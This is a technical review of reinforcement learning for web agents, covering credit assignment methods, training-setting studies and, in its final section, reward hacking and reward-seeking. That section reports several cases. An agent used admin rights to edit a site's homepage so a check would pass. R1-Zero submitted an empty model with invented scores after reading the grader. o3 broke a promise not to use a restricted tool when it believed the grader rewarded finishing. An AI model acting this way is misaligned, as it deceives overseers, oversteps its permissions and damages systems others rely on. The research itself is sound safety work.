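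The fair comparison between WebRL and MiRA is 35.1% against 43.0%, because both scores use Gemma as the base model. WebRL's scores with Llama are higher, but reports of them differ. Qi and colleagues originally reported 42.4%. Wang and colleagues tested the released model with their own software and got 38.8%, with repeated tests ranging from 37.6% to 40.0%. The abstract of the March version gives 38.4%, but its results table gives 38.8%, so the abstract is probably wrong.

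The November version also tests the strength of the shaping:

| Shaping weight $w$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

The best result in these runs is 36.4%, lower than the main experiment's 43.0%, because they didn't use its full six-phase training. A weight of 0.1 had almost no effect, and weights of 0.5 and 0.8 made the agent worse than no shaping. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent pursuing milestones at the expense of the task. All five scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, the size of the benchmark's test set, so the team may have chosen the weight on the same tasks used for the final test. That would make the 43.0% slightly too high.

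With MiRA, the share of attempts that got stuck midway fell from about 33% after imitation to 21%, but the share with wrong endings, such as stopping on the wrong page or giving a wrong answer, rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrong endings partly to the judge, which often accepts the right final page without checking the answer, and milestones can't correct that error in the final reward.

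They also don't help an agent that never reaches the first milestone.

### Comparing actions taken from the same page

A different remedy, GiGPO, uses only the final reward. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) noticed that attempts at the same task often pass through the same page. GiGPO collects all the actions the agent took from that page and compares what happened after each one.

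In their example, the page is a list of search results. In one attempt the agent opens the second item, sees that it's wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another attempt it clicks "Next Page" from the same list and eventually fails. GiGPO discounts the final reward by the number of steps that remain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the three actions compare as follows:

| Action from the results page | Steps until the purchase | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
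|---|---|---|---|
| Open the first item | 1 | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open the second item | 3 | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Click "Next Page" | never | 0 | −0.54 |

The step advantage is the discounted reward minus 0.54, the average of the three. GiGPO adds it to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt. The wrong item still gets a positive score because its attempt succeeded, but it now gets less credit than the right one.

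Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products. It raised the success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 56.8% with GRPO to 67.4%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 75.2%. Part of this gain came from a separate change: no longer dividing advantages by the standard deviation. With the division kept, GiGPO reached 65.0% and 72.8%, so the step comparison itself added about 8 and 7 points. In a test on simulated household tasks, the comparison added only about half a second to a six-minute round of training.

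GiGPO needs pages to repeat exactly. If none do, it is the same as GRPO. On a live shop, a changed advertisement or stock count would prevent a match, and according to *KnowGPO* (2026), repeats are rare when agents search the open web. Feng and colleagues suggest matching pages that are merely similar. This would find more matches but could also group pages with important differences, such as two product pages with different prices.

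Several papers from 2026 extend the idea:

- *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026) joins the attempts into a graph of states and the moves between them, so that a step can get credit from attempts other than its own. It reports WebShop gains over GRPO of 7.3 and 5.3 points for models of the same two sizes.
- *Back to the Definition* (2026) also uses a graph and reports gains of 25.5 and 16.7 points.
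- *Gated-BEPO* (2026) relies more on step-level credit where the evidence for it is strong and more on the final outcome elsewhere. Its gains over the best competing method are at most 4.1 points.
- *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) doesn't wait for pages to repeat. A judge model picks important moments in an attempt, and the agent then continues from each of them again to show how the chance of success changed.

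The gains in the first two papers aren't comparable. *Back to the Definition* beat the earlier graph method by only 3.6 points on WebShop, so the earlier method must have led GRPO by at least 13 points in that experiment, compared with 5 to 7 points in its own paper. GRPO probably did much worse in one set of experiments than in the other. Continuing from the middle of an attempt requires restoring the website to an earlier state, which isn't possible on most live sites.

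### Rewarding steps that match a reference

Giving every step its own reward removes the credit assignment problem. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) does this for the office tasks in WorkArena, which come with scripts that solve them. It splits each scripted solution into separate steps. At each step, the model sees the page and the earlier actions and writes several candidate replies, which GRPO compares with one another.

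A reply earns 0.1 for the correct format. It earns another 1 if the action exactly matches the script's, or 0.1 if only the type of action matches, such as a click on the wrong button. It loses 0.9 if any text follows the marker that closes the action.

Zhuang and colleagues' per-step rewards raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 30.2% after imitation to 46.8%, slightly above GPT-4o's 42.7%. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter models gained 10 and 12 points over imitation. The study compared the agent with imitation and with other per-step rewards, but not with training on the final outcome, so it isn't clear whether per-step rewards would have worked better than that.

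The approach gives almost no reward to an action that starts a different valid route. WebArena rejected reference sequences because of the same weakness. Like behaviour cloning, the approach also gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

Zhuang and colleagues also tried giving more partial credit, based on how closely the text of the action resembled the script's. The average reward quickly rose to nearly 0.6, then became unstable, while the replies shrank to almost nothing. The model had learned to repeat the most common click in its prompts, because that click often resembled the right answer. A second version gave partial credit only for the details of the action, such as which button to click, and the model then wrote endless actions after the closing marker. Zhuang and colleagues call their own stricter reward "sparse", by which they mean that it has only a few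 possible values, although the model still receives it at every step.

### Evolution strategies

Zheng and colleagues avoid the question of which step earned the reward by changing the model's weights directly. Their method, Agentic ESOpt, makes many copies of the model and adds a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. Each copy attempts the tasks, and the original model then moves towards the noise that did well and away from the noise that did badly:

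$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{R}_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $G$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $\hat{R}_i$ is that copy's reward relative to the others, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The reward applies to a whole copy of the model, so the formula has no sum over steps.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on Sudoku puzzles, where a 4-billion-parameter model fills in at most one cell per step and gets a reward only for a complete solution:

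| Empty cells | PPO | GRPO | Agentic ESOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| 10 | 56.3% | 67.7% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 0% | 40.6% | 53.1% |

The pattern fits the argument that evolution strategies work better on long tasks. But the test had only 32 puzzles of each length, so their lead at 15 cells is a difference of four puzzles. They also did worse than GRPO at 10 cells.

On WebArena-Lite, Agentic ESOpt raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate from 29.5% to 36.2%. The paper has no reinforcement-learning result for comparison, because training all the model's weights would have taken more memory than the team's four graphics cards had. Evolution strategies need only enough memory to run the model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they used 8.4 gigabytes, compared with 58.9 for GRPO.

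The saving requires more attempts. In the Sudoku experiment, Agentic ESOpt used 32 copies where GRPO used groups of eight. The total computation was similar because each attempt needed less of it, but on live websites the browsing itself is slow. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less attractive when each attempt uses a lot of time or other resources. They also mention a concern from earlier research that random noise moves many weights in directions unrelated to the task, which might damage other abilities.

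### The case for rewarding only the outcome

The best argument for a plain outcome reward is that it has worked well. Yang and colleagues' agent reached 68.4% on live websites with attempts of up to 30 steps and no credit for individual steps. Averaging over many attempts seems to be good enough at that length, although step-level credit might have produced the same agent with fewer training attempts.

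Intermediate rewards also allow a new form of reward hacking, in which the agent earns them without completing the task. The repeated click in Zhuang and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example, and MiRA's decline at high shaping weights is probably a milder one. When Zhou, Yang and colleagues had a model approve individual steps, the agent ended up doing worse than before training. GiGPO and evolution strategies carry less of this risk because they use only the final reward.

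They can't help when every attempt fails, but milestones can still distinguish an attempt that found the right sofa from one that never left the home page. Milestones are therefore most useful for long tasks that the agent can start but rarely finishes. Wang and colleagues suggest phasing out the milestone reward during training so that the finished agent depends only on the real goal, but they haven't tested this.

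It seems sensible for most developers to start with the outcome reward alone, then add step-level comparison if the practice sites are self-hosted and pages often repeat, since it has almost no overhead. Milestones take more work and need a strong model to write and check them. The weight given to them also needs to be tested against the real success rate, because the shaped reward can rise while the agent gets worse.

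## Training settings that change the result

The weight on milestone rewards is one of many settings a developer has to choose before training. Comparing options takes a lot of compute because each trial is a complete training run, but two groups have done it for web agents. Vattikonda and colleagues trained agents on self-hosted sites with 1,370 random combinations of settings, and Yang and colleagues changed one setting at a time on live websites.

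### Imitation, reinforcement learning, or both

Vattikonda and colleagues trained a student model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate the successful attempts of a teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B. They then continued training with GRPO from checkpoints saved during the imitation stage. They tested the agents on new versions of the training tasks and on tasks that never appeared in training.

| Agent | MiniWoB++, practised | MiniWoB++, new | WorkArena, practised | WorkArena, new |
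|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Imitation only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Both | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |
| Teacher | 63.2% | 61.9% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.7% | 64.3% | 42.1% | 55.7% |

Training with both imitation and reinforcement learning produced the best student in every column. The 12-point gain over imitation alone on practised MiniWoB++ tasks is almost four standard errors. The 2.4-point gain on new WorkArena tasks is less than one standard error and covers only seven tasks, so reinforcement learning may not have helped there.

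Reinforcement learning alone helped on MiniWoB++, where the student already succeeded about 30% of the time, but not on the WorkArena tasks the student practised, where it started at 8%. This fits the argument that an agent needs a reasonable number of early successes to learn this way.

The Qwen results were similar. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 57.0% on practised MiniWoB++ tasks after imitation and 65.0% after both stages. Here the second stage was filtered behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to imitate its own successful attempts. The researchers found it more stable than GRPO. So this method can work well, even though it failed badly in Yang and colleagues' live-website experiment.

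On WorkArena, the Llama agents levelled off at around 40% after nine or ten epochs. They never solved 14 of the 33 tasks, many of which involve sorting or filtering lists. Solving the other 19 every time would give a score of only 58%. Vattikonda and colleagues blame the teacher's own limitations and the sparse reward. More training of the same kind is unlikely to help with a task that neither the teacher nor the student ever solves.

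### When to switch to reinforcement learning

Generating demonstrations with a large teacher takes a lot of computation. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly nine times as much per token as an 8-billion-parameter one, and many of its attempts fail and are discarded. Vattikonda and colleagues count all of this computation, including the failed attempts, in the total for imitation.

One study compared agents by total training computation, measured in exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations). On new MiniWoB++ tasks, the success rate of agents trained only by imitation peaked after about 11 exaFLOPs. Agents that switched early from imitation to reinforcement learning reached the same success rate after about 6 exaFLOPs, then kept improving. They must therefore have switched before using much more than half the computation that imitation alone needed to peak. Agents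 trained with reinforcement learning from the start, without imitation, did much worse.

The 45% saving applies to runs that performed well. The imitation run was among the best 10% of its kind, and each reinforcement-learning result is the average of the best two runs out of ten. A developer who can do only one run should expect a smaller saving. The figure also excludes the 1,370 runs this study used to find good settings.

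### How the study estimates the best value of each setting

Testing a setting properly is difficult because settings interact. A larger batch may look worse only because it needs a different learning rate. Vattikonda and colleagues therefore compare the best result that each value achieved in combination with any of the other settings:

1. They train agents with random combinations of ten settings.
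2. They draw a random sample from the completed runs. The same run can appear more than once, and runs with rarely tested values have a higher chance of selection.
3. They find the best run in the sample and record its value for the setting in question, such as a temperature of 0.25.
4. They repeat the draw 1,000 times. The share of draws that a value wins is an estimate of the probability that it belongs to the best configuration.

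This technique, called bootstrapping, reuses existing runs, so the 1,000 repetitions require no more training. The analysis covers three starting points: the untrained student, the student after 2.5 exaFLOPs of imitation, and the student after 7.6 exaFLOPs of imitation.

| Setting | Values tried | No warm-up | After warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
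| Discount factor | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 1 | above 0.9 | about 0.5 after a long warm-up |
| Curriculum | on, off | on | off |
| Error messages | on, off | on | no benefit |
| Group-relative advantage | on, off | off | on |
| Division by the standard deviation | on, off | on | less useful |
| Probability ratio and clipping | on, off | off | can help after a long warm-up |
| Dropping uniform groups | on, off | on | on |
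| Learning rate | 5×10<sup>−7</sup>, 10<sup>−6</sup>, 5×10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Batch size | 64, 256, 512, 1,024 | 512 | 512 |

The table is a good list of things to try, but the evidence for any one entry is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The listed values, including the curriculum's own two settings, allow about 80,000 combinations, and the search covered less than 2% of them. Most of the bootstrap results also depend on a few runs. In an ordinary bootstrap with equal weights, the best run appears in about 63% of samples, and one of the top three runs is the best in about 95% of samples. If those three runs did well by luck, their settings would still look good. The paper describes its estimates as unbiased, but this isn't generally true of a maximum, because no sample can contain a better run than the best one completed.

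The results also come from models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on English-language websites and tasks that a good agent finishes in two to ten steps. It isn't entirely clear which tasks the scores cover, because the main text mentions 30 MiniWoB++ tasks and 33 WorkArena tasks, while the appendix lists 122 and 31.

### Sampling temperature and discounting

Temperature controls how random the agent's choices are. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, it samples them at those rates, but the less likely token's probability falls to about 6% at 0.5 and 0.4% at 0.25.

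A temperature of 0.25 leaves little room for exploration, so it is surprising that it worked best at every level of warm-up. This may be because a reply contains many tokens and a single bad one can break a command, so a weak model may benefit from less random sampling.

Other studies point towards higher temperatures. Yang and colleagues trained at 0.8, and Wei and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 1.0. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions by searching the web, found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 hurt performance more than either of the other two changes to reinforcement learning it tested. Varied sampling probably helps more on search tasks than on the short forms in MiniWoB++. A developer should test a low and a high temperature before committing to a long run.

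The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much credit early steps get for a success at the end. In a five-step attempt, the first action gets $\gamma^4$ of the reward, which is 66% when $\gamma$ is 0.9 but only 6% when it is 0.5. Over ten steps, a factor of 0.5 leaves the first action with 0.2%, so early steps in longer tasks would get almost no training signal. Yang and colleagues don't discount. Vattikonda and colleagues found that 0.5 suited heavily warmed-up agents, and suggest that it makes them optimise more aggressively on tasks they already handle well.

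### Advantages, clipping and the size of updates

The best way to turn rewards into updates depended on the amount of imitation training. Untrained students learned better from raw rewards of 1 and −1, while students warmed up with imitation learned better from rewards measured relative to the group. Vattikonda and colleagues have no firm explanation for this difference.

Clipping slowed down students with little or no warm-up, because they had a lot to learn and needed large updates. It could help students with a long warm-up, because a large update might destroy what they had already learned. The study's results come from clipping whole actions, so they may not apply to the looser per-token clipping that Yang and colleagues use.

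Vattikonda and colleagues suggest that such differences arise because imitation sharply lowers the model's entropy. The temperature results don't fit this explanation well. If imitation makes models too predictable, they should benefit from a higher temperature, but the best value was 0.25 for all three starting points.

Researchers agree more about the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights. The best value in the search was 10<sup>−6</sup>. Wei and colleagues also used this value. Yang and colleagues used it for their 4-billion-parameter model and half of it for their 8-billion-parameter model. Both groups used learning rates 10 to 50 times higher for imitation.

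A batch size of 512 did best in the search. Yang and colleagues use 256 and Wei and colleagues use 16, but these figures aren't directly comparable because batch size may be measured in attempts, steps or something else.

### What the agent sees and remembers

Yang and colleagues tested three changes to the agent's input. Each run started from the same warmed-up 4-billion-parameter model and allowed up to 15 steps per attempt.

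| Input during training and testing | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard input | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Two recent screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No notes from the browser | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
| No earlier reasoning | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

Removing the agent's earlier reasoning, which serves as its memory, hurt performance by far the most. Without it, the agent has to work out its plan again at every step.

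On Online-Mind2Web, the agent without access to its earlier reasoning scored 41.3% after reinforcement learning, below the 47.0% the warmed-up model scored with its usual input before reinforcement learning. The ablation probably overstates the value of earlier reasoning somewhat, because the warm-up had taught the model to rely on it. A model trained without it from the start might have learned to compensate, for example by writing better notes.

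Yang and colleagues' browser notes added 5 to 8 points, although Vattikonda and colleagues found that error messages don't help after a warm-up. Those error messages report only invalid actions, which a warmed-up agent seldom attempts. The browser notes also report what valid actions did, so the agent can respond straight away if one had no effect.

Adding a second screenshot didn't help, and it increased training time from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. Old screenshots seem mostly redundant for an agent that writes down what it sees.

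### How many steps to allow in training

A short step limit makes attempts cheap but prevents the agent from finishing long tasks. A long limit allows more exploration, including a lot of aimless clicking. Yang and colleagues compared three fixed limits with their two-stage schedule:

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
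| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

The low scores on the two harder benchmarks with a ten-step limit make sense, because the limit cuts off many reasonable attempts. The larger model that supplied the demonstrations averaged 8.0 steps on WebVoyager, 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop. Attempts that are cut off get a reward of 0, so training discourages the agent from taking a careful approach.

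The staged schedule did best on all three benchmarks, but it beat a fixed limit of 15 steps by only 0.7 to 4 points. Part of that lead could be luck. If the 15-step run stopped after the first stage's 90 rounds, the staged agent also trained for 50 more rounds.

*Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference for Gemma 3 12B trained with filtered behaviour cloning. On 427 WebVoyager tasks, the untrained model scored 55.8%. It scored 59.1% after training with a fixed limit of 10 steps, 45.2% with a fixed limit of 30, and 64.8% with a limit that grew from 10 to 30.

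In a smaller experiment on WebArena, Shen and colleagues looked at what agents learned under different step limits in training. With a limit of five steps, the agent improved quickly, then got worse. In tests, it often stopped too early, even though it was allowed 30 steps. With a training limit of 20, the agent at first learned to go back and try random links, because some successful attempts happened to include those actions. It recovered only after several more rounds of training.

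A long limit may have done much more harm here than in Yang and colleagues' experiment because filtered cloning, unlike GRPO, never penalises wandering that ends in failure, and because their agent began with a warm-up.

Shen and colleagues also tried two ways of raising the step limit. Adding one step per round gave a 29.5% success rate on WebArena, and raising the limit from 10 to 20 to 30 steps gave 32.25%. The test set had only 62 tasks, so the gap is less than two tasks. The slower schedule also reached only 20 steps by the end of the ten rounds, so the result doesn't show that gradual increases are worse.

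A developer can set the limit from the agent's own successes. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, did this for agents that use software through text commands instead of a browser. Their rule updates the limit $K$ after each round:

$$K_{t+1} = 0.9\,K_t + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10),$$

where $P_{90}$ is the length that 90% of recent successful attempts stay within. If the limit is 15 and $P_{90}$ is 12, the target is 22 and the next limit is 15.7. The extra ten steps give the agent room to solve harder tasks, and the limit can also fall if successful attempts get shorter.

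With a fixed step limit, success on the simulated phone-and-shopping apps rose steeply as the limit increased from 10 to 30 steps, then stayed flat up to 60 while compute use kept rising. On function-calling tasks, success had already levelled off at 20 steps. The adaptive limit beat steadily growing limits in both settings and with both model sizes. With a 14-billion-parameter model on the simulated apps, it reached 77.9% success, compared with 67.5% for the best growing schedule. Nobody has tested the adaptive rule on web agents, but the length of successful attempts is easy to measure and gives a sensible starting point for the limit.

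*Long-MDR* (2026) reports a similar problem with long step limits for research agents. A run that allowed 75 steps from the start did no better early on than one that allowed 25, and the 75-step run's test score later fell.

### Why dropping uniform groups helps and a curriculum can hurt

Dropping groups in which every attempt earns the same reward helps because the software replaces them with informative groups, in which rewards differ. When Yang and colleagues kept the uniform groups, the number of informative groups varied from round to round, and the training reward and test success rate became less stable and rose more slowly.

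The comparison is by training round, though, and the version that drops groups makes more attempts per round. Its advantage would be smaller at an equal number of attempts, which is the comparison that matters when browsing uses most of the training resources.

A curriculum has a similar purpose. Vattikonda and colleagues choose tasks on which the agent's average reward is close to a target, so that it trains less on tasks that are too easy or too hard. This helped untrained students, which would otherwise spend most of their attempts on tasks they couldn't do, but it hurt warmed-up students, probably because they trained mostly on hard tasks and too little on ones they could already do fairly well.

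Dropping uniform groups reduces training on easier tasks much less than a narrowly targeted curriculum does. Suppose the agent succeeds at one task 50% of the time and at another 80% of the time. With groups of five, the chance of a mixed group is 94% for the first task and 67% for the second, so the easier task still gets 72% as many useful groups. If a curriculum instead targets a 50% success rate and multiplies each task's weight by $e^{-d/0.1}$, where $d$ is the distance from the target, the easier task gets $e^{-3}$, or 5%, of the harder task's weight. The agent then rarely practises the easier task, even though it still fails at it 20% of the time.

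A curriculum also relies on difficulty estimates from earlier attempts, which go out of date as the agent improves, while dropping groups uses the rewards the current agent has just earned. WebRL's filter falls between the two and keeps a much wider range of tasks, and its agents improved after a warm-up. The problem may therefore be narrow curricula rather than curricula in general.

### How often to reuse each batch

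Training can go through each batch of attempts more than once. This saves browsing time, but the model changes during each pass, so the attempts reflect its current behavior less and less.

Yang and colleagues found that two passes worked best. With one pass, the agent learned more slowly and had a lower test success rate. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the test success rate peaked early and then declined. Regularly testing the agent on tasks it doesn't practise can help developers catch this decline, which they would miss if they watched only the training reward.

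### Allowing more steps at test time

Wei and colleagues found that a higher step limit during testing raised success rates for prompted agents, agents trained by imitation, and agents trained by reinforcement learning. An agent with more steps can look at more pages and recover from more mistakes.

Another experiment on WebArena-Lite compared prompting the model for only an action with prompting it to write down its thinking first.

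| Model | Success, action only | Success, thinking first | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.2% | 6.1% | from 6 to 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 8.5% | from 7 to 11 |
| o4-mini | 15.9% | 36.9% | from 5 to 10 |

The replies stayed about the same length, so the thinking prompt mainly led the models to take more steps. Wei and colleagues conclude that extra steps are a good way to use more computation. But the prompt also changed how the models reasoned, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the extra steps from the effect of the different reasoning.

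Shen and colleagues made a more direct comparison using an untrained Gemma model. Asking the agent to check again when it announced that it had finished raised its success rate from about 24% to at least 28%. Spending the same computation on longer thinking or on several candidate actions per step raised it by less than 3 points. Repeated checking sometimes led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones. The test also had only 62 tasks, so the gain from checking is only about three tasks.

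Extra steps stop helping once the agent has enough to finish most tasks. Yang and colleagues raised the test limit of their 8-billion-parameter agent from 30 to 50 steps, and its average success rate rose from 68.7% to 69.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

### Choosing settings in practice

| Choice | Evidence | Sign of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start reinforcement learning after a short warm-up | Vattikonda and colleagues' compute comparison | Too early: most groups fail completely. Too late: attempts at the same task look nearly identical |
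| Test both a low and a high temperature | Conflicting results, with good agents trained at 0.25, 0.8 and 1.0 | Too low: little variety between attempts. Too high: many broken commands |
| Start with about 15 steps, then allow 30 | Yang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues, on live websites | Too short: the agent gives up early or runs out of steps. Too long: it wanders |
| Keep earlier reasoning and notes from the browser | Yang and colleagues' largest effects | The agent repeats failed actions or forgets requirements |
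| Replace uniform groups | Both studies of training settings | The training reward swings from round to round |
| Use a narrow curriculum only with a weak starting model | Vattikonda and colleagues' search | Success falls on tasks the agent used to do well |
| Go through each batch twice | One comparison by Yang and colleagues | The training reward stays high while test success falls |

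## How agents earn the reward without doing the task

If the training reward stays high while test success falls, the agent may be reward hacking, which means exploiting a mistake in the success check. Reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat any attempt that passes the check, even one that skipped the task or damaged the website.

### Why training finds a check's mistakes

Every success check makes mistakes, but some do much more harm in training than others. Suppose a judge model accepts a share $a$ of real successes and a share $b$ of failures. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns an average reward of

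$$ap + b(1-p).$$

With $a = 0.7$, $b = 0.1$ and $p = 0.3$, this is 0.28. Random mistakes slow training but don't misdirect it, because the agent still earns more reward by succeeding more often.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. Suppose the same judge accepts half of all failed attempts that end with a confident description of the sofa in the cart. An agent that never looks for the sofa but always ends with this description earns 0.5, so training favours the false description over honest attempts. The agent only has to produce it by chance a few times. If an attempt with the false description is the only one in a group of five to pass, it gets an advantage of +2.0, the same as a real success. As the agent uses the description more often, the judge's error rate rises even though the judge hasn't changed, so an accuracy figure measured before training doesn't capture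 the increase.

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.64 from honest attempts, so the false description no longer earns it more reward. The gain from reward hacking should therefore be largest on tasks that the agent rarely completes.

### The edited homepage

Vattikonda and colleagues found a clear case during long training runs on WorkArena. One task asks the agent to order hardware, which it is meant to do through the product catalogue. The agent instead used its full administrative rights on the site to add a direct link to the order form on its homepage, and the attempt passed the success check.

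The edit stayed in place after the attempt ended, so other agents that later used the site found a changed homepage and failed for reasons unrelated to their own decisions. Agents also created and deleted other page elements in ways that saved clicks but made the site unstable. These observations from training don't show how common such edits are.

The account allowed far more than the task required. Ordering a laptop requires browsing the catalogue and submitting a form, not redesigning pages. The check was also at fault, because it verified the requested result and ignored all other changes. Correcting either fault would have dealt with this shortcut, but each correction also covers cases that the other misses. A restricted account can't stop an agent from ordering two laptops, because the task requires permission to order. A better check can withhold the reward for an edit but doesn't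 undo it, so the edit remains in place for the next agent.

Lasting edits can also distort training, because GRPO assumes that all attempts in a group start from the same state. Suppose the first of five attempts edits the homepage and passes, and the edit then makes the other four fail. The first attempt gets an advantage of +2.0 and the others get −0.5 each. Training would strongly reinforce the edit and discourage the intended route, even if that route works on an unedited site.

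### A weak judge and two diverging curves

Yang and colleagues saw a different kind of reward hacking when they used Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a judge, to score attempts on live websites. The agent's training reward rose higher than it did with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but its success rate on Online-Mind2Web ended up much lower.

The training reward curve mostly reflects how often the training judge accepts the agent's practice attempts. The test success curve comes from a different judge and from tasks that the agent doesn't practise. If the agent is getting better at the tasks, both curves should rise. If only the training reward rises, one likely explanation is that the agent has learned to fail in ways that the training judge more often accepts as successes.

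Reusing each batch of attempts too often can produce the same pattern as exploiting the training judge. A developer can tell the two problems apart by having a more reliable judge or a person check a sample of recent practice attempts. If the attempts really succeeded, the agent has probably become too specialised in its practice tasks. If they didn't, the agent is exploiting the training judge.

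The comparison is uninformative if the same judge scores both training and testing, as in PAE's WebVoyager experiment, or if the training and testing judges are different but make the same mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts. When they used it to train the agent, both curves closely followed those from training with GPT-4.1. This judge was no larger than the one the agent had exploited, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure. Its training examples were web agents' attempts, which probably included many failures that looked like successes. It may still have weaknesses that the agent would find in a longer run.

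### Does reinforcement learning make models more likely to cheat?

The homepage edit and the weak judge are both browser cases, and each could be a problem specific to its setup. Reinforcement learning may also make models more likely to exploit checks in general, but the evidence for this comes from coding and other computer tasks rather than browser tasks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as building a data pipeline or searching service logs. The models had files and a command line but no network access. A program recorded every command and flagged shortcuts, including reading hidden answers, altering the grading code and faking intermediate results.

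The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of the scored runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four families of tasks. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the checking script, found that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented scores.

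Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks without adding new shortcuts:

| Model | Shortcuts on standard tasks | Shortcuts on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. This fits the earlier calculation, because a shortcut is worth more when an honest attempt is less likely to succeed. In chained tasks, the rate also jumped at the fifth step, the first one whose result the agent couldn't check. Agents often can't check their results in web tasks on live sites either, because they can't see what the judge will accept.

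The DeepSeek comparison is good evidence that heavy reinforcement learning can go with much more cheating, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in all of their later training, not just in whether it used reinforcement learning. R1-Zero is also an extreme case, since it had no supervised warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5's low cheating rates suggest that other parts of training can reduce cheating, but they don't show which.

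### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

An agent can exploit a check without knowing that the check exists. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles because this happened to earn reward. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, reasons about what will earn reward and acts on its conclusion. It might even avoid cheating on a test because it expects to be caught, in which case it behaves well only as long as it believes that someone is checking.

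Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking at several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Their method works as follows:

1. They write synthetic articles and papers which state that the grader rewards one behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
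2. They train a copy of the model on these documents, so that it comes to believe them.
3. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same task and measure how much their behaviour differs.

The swap is necessary because a single set of documents could change the model's behaviour just by mentioning one option often. If the model follows the grader in both versions, frequent mention is a much less likely explanation.

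In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was therefore far more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern on a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report. On 14 coding tests, the model also followed the grader's preferred style more often on average as training progressed, though the strength of the trend varied by test. Its sensitivity to other authorities'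 preferences changed comparatively little.

It isn't clear how general the o3 finding is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

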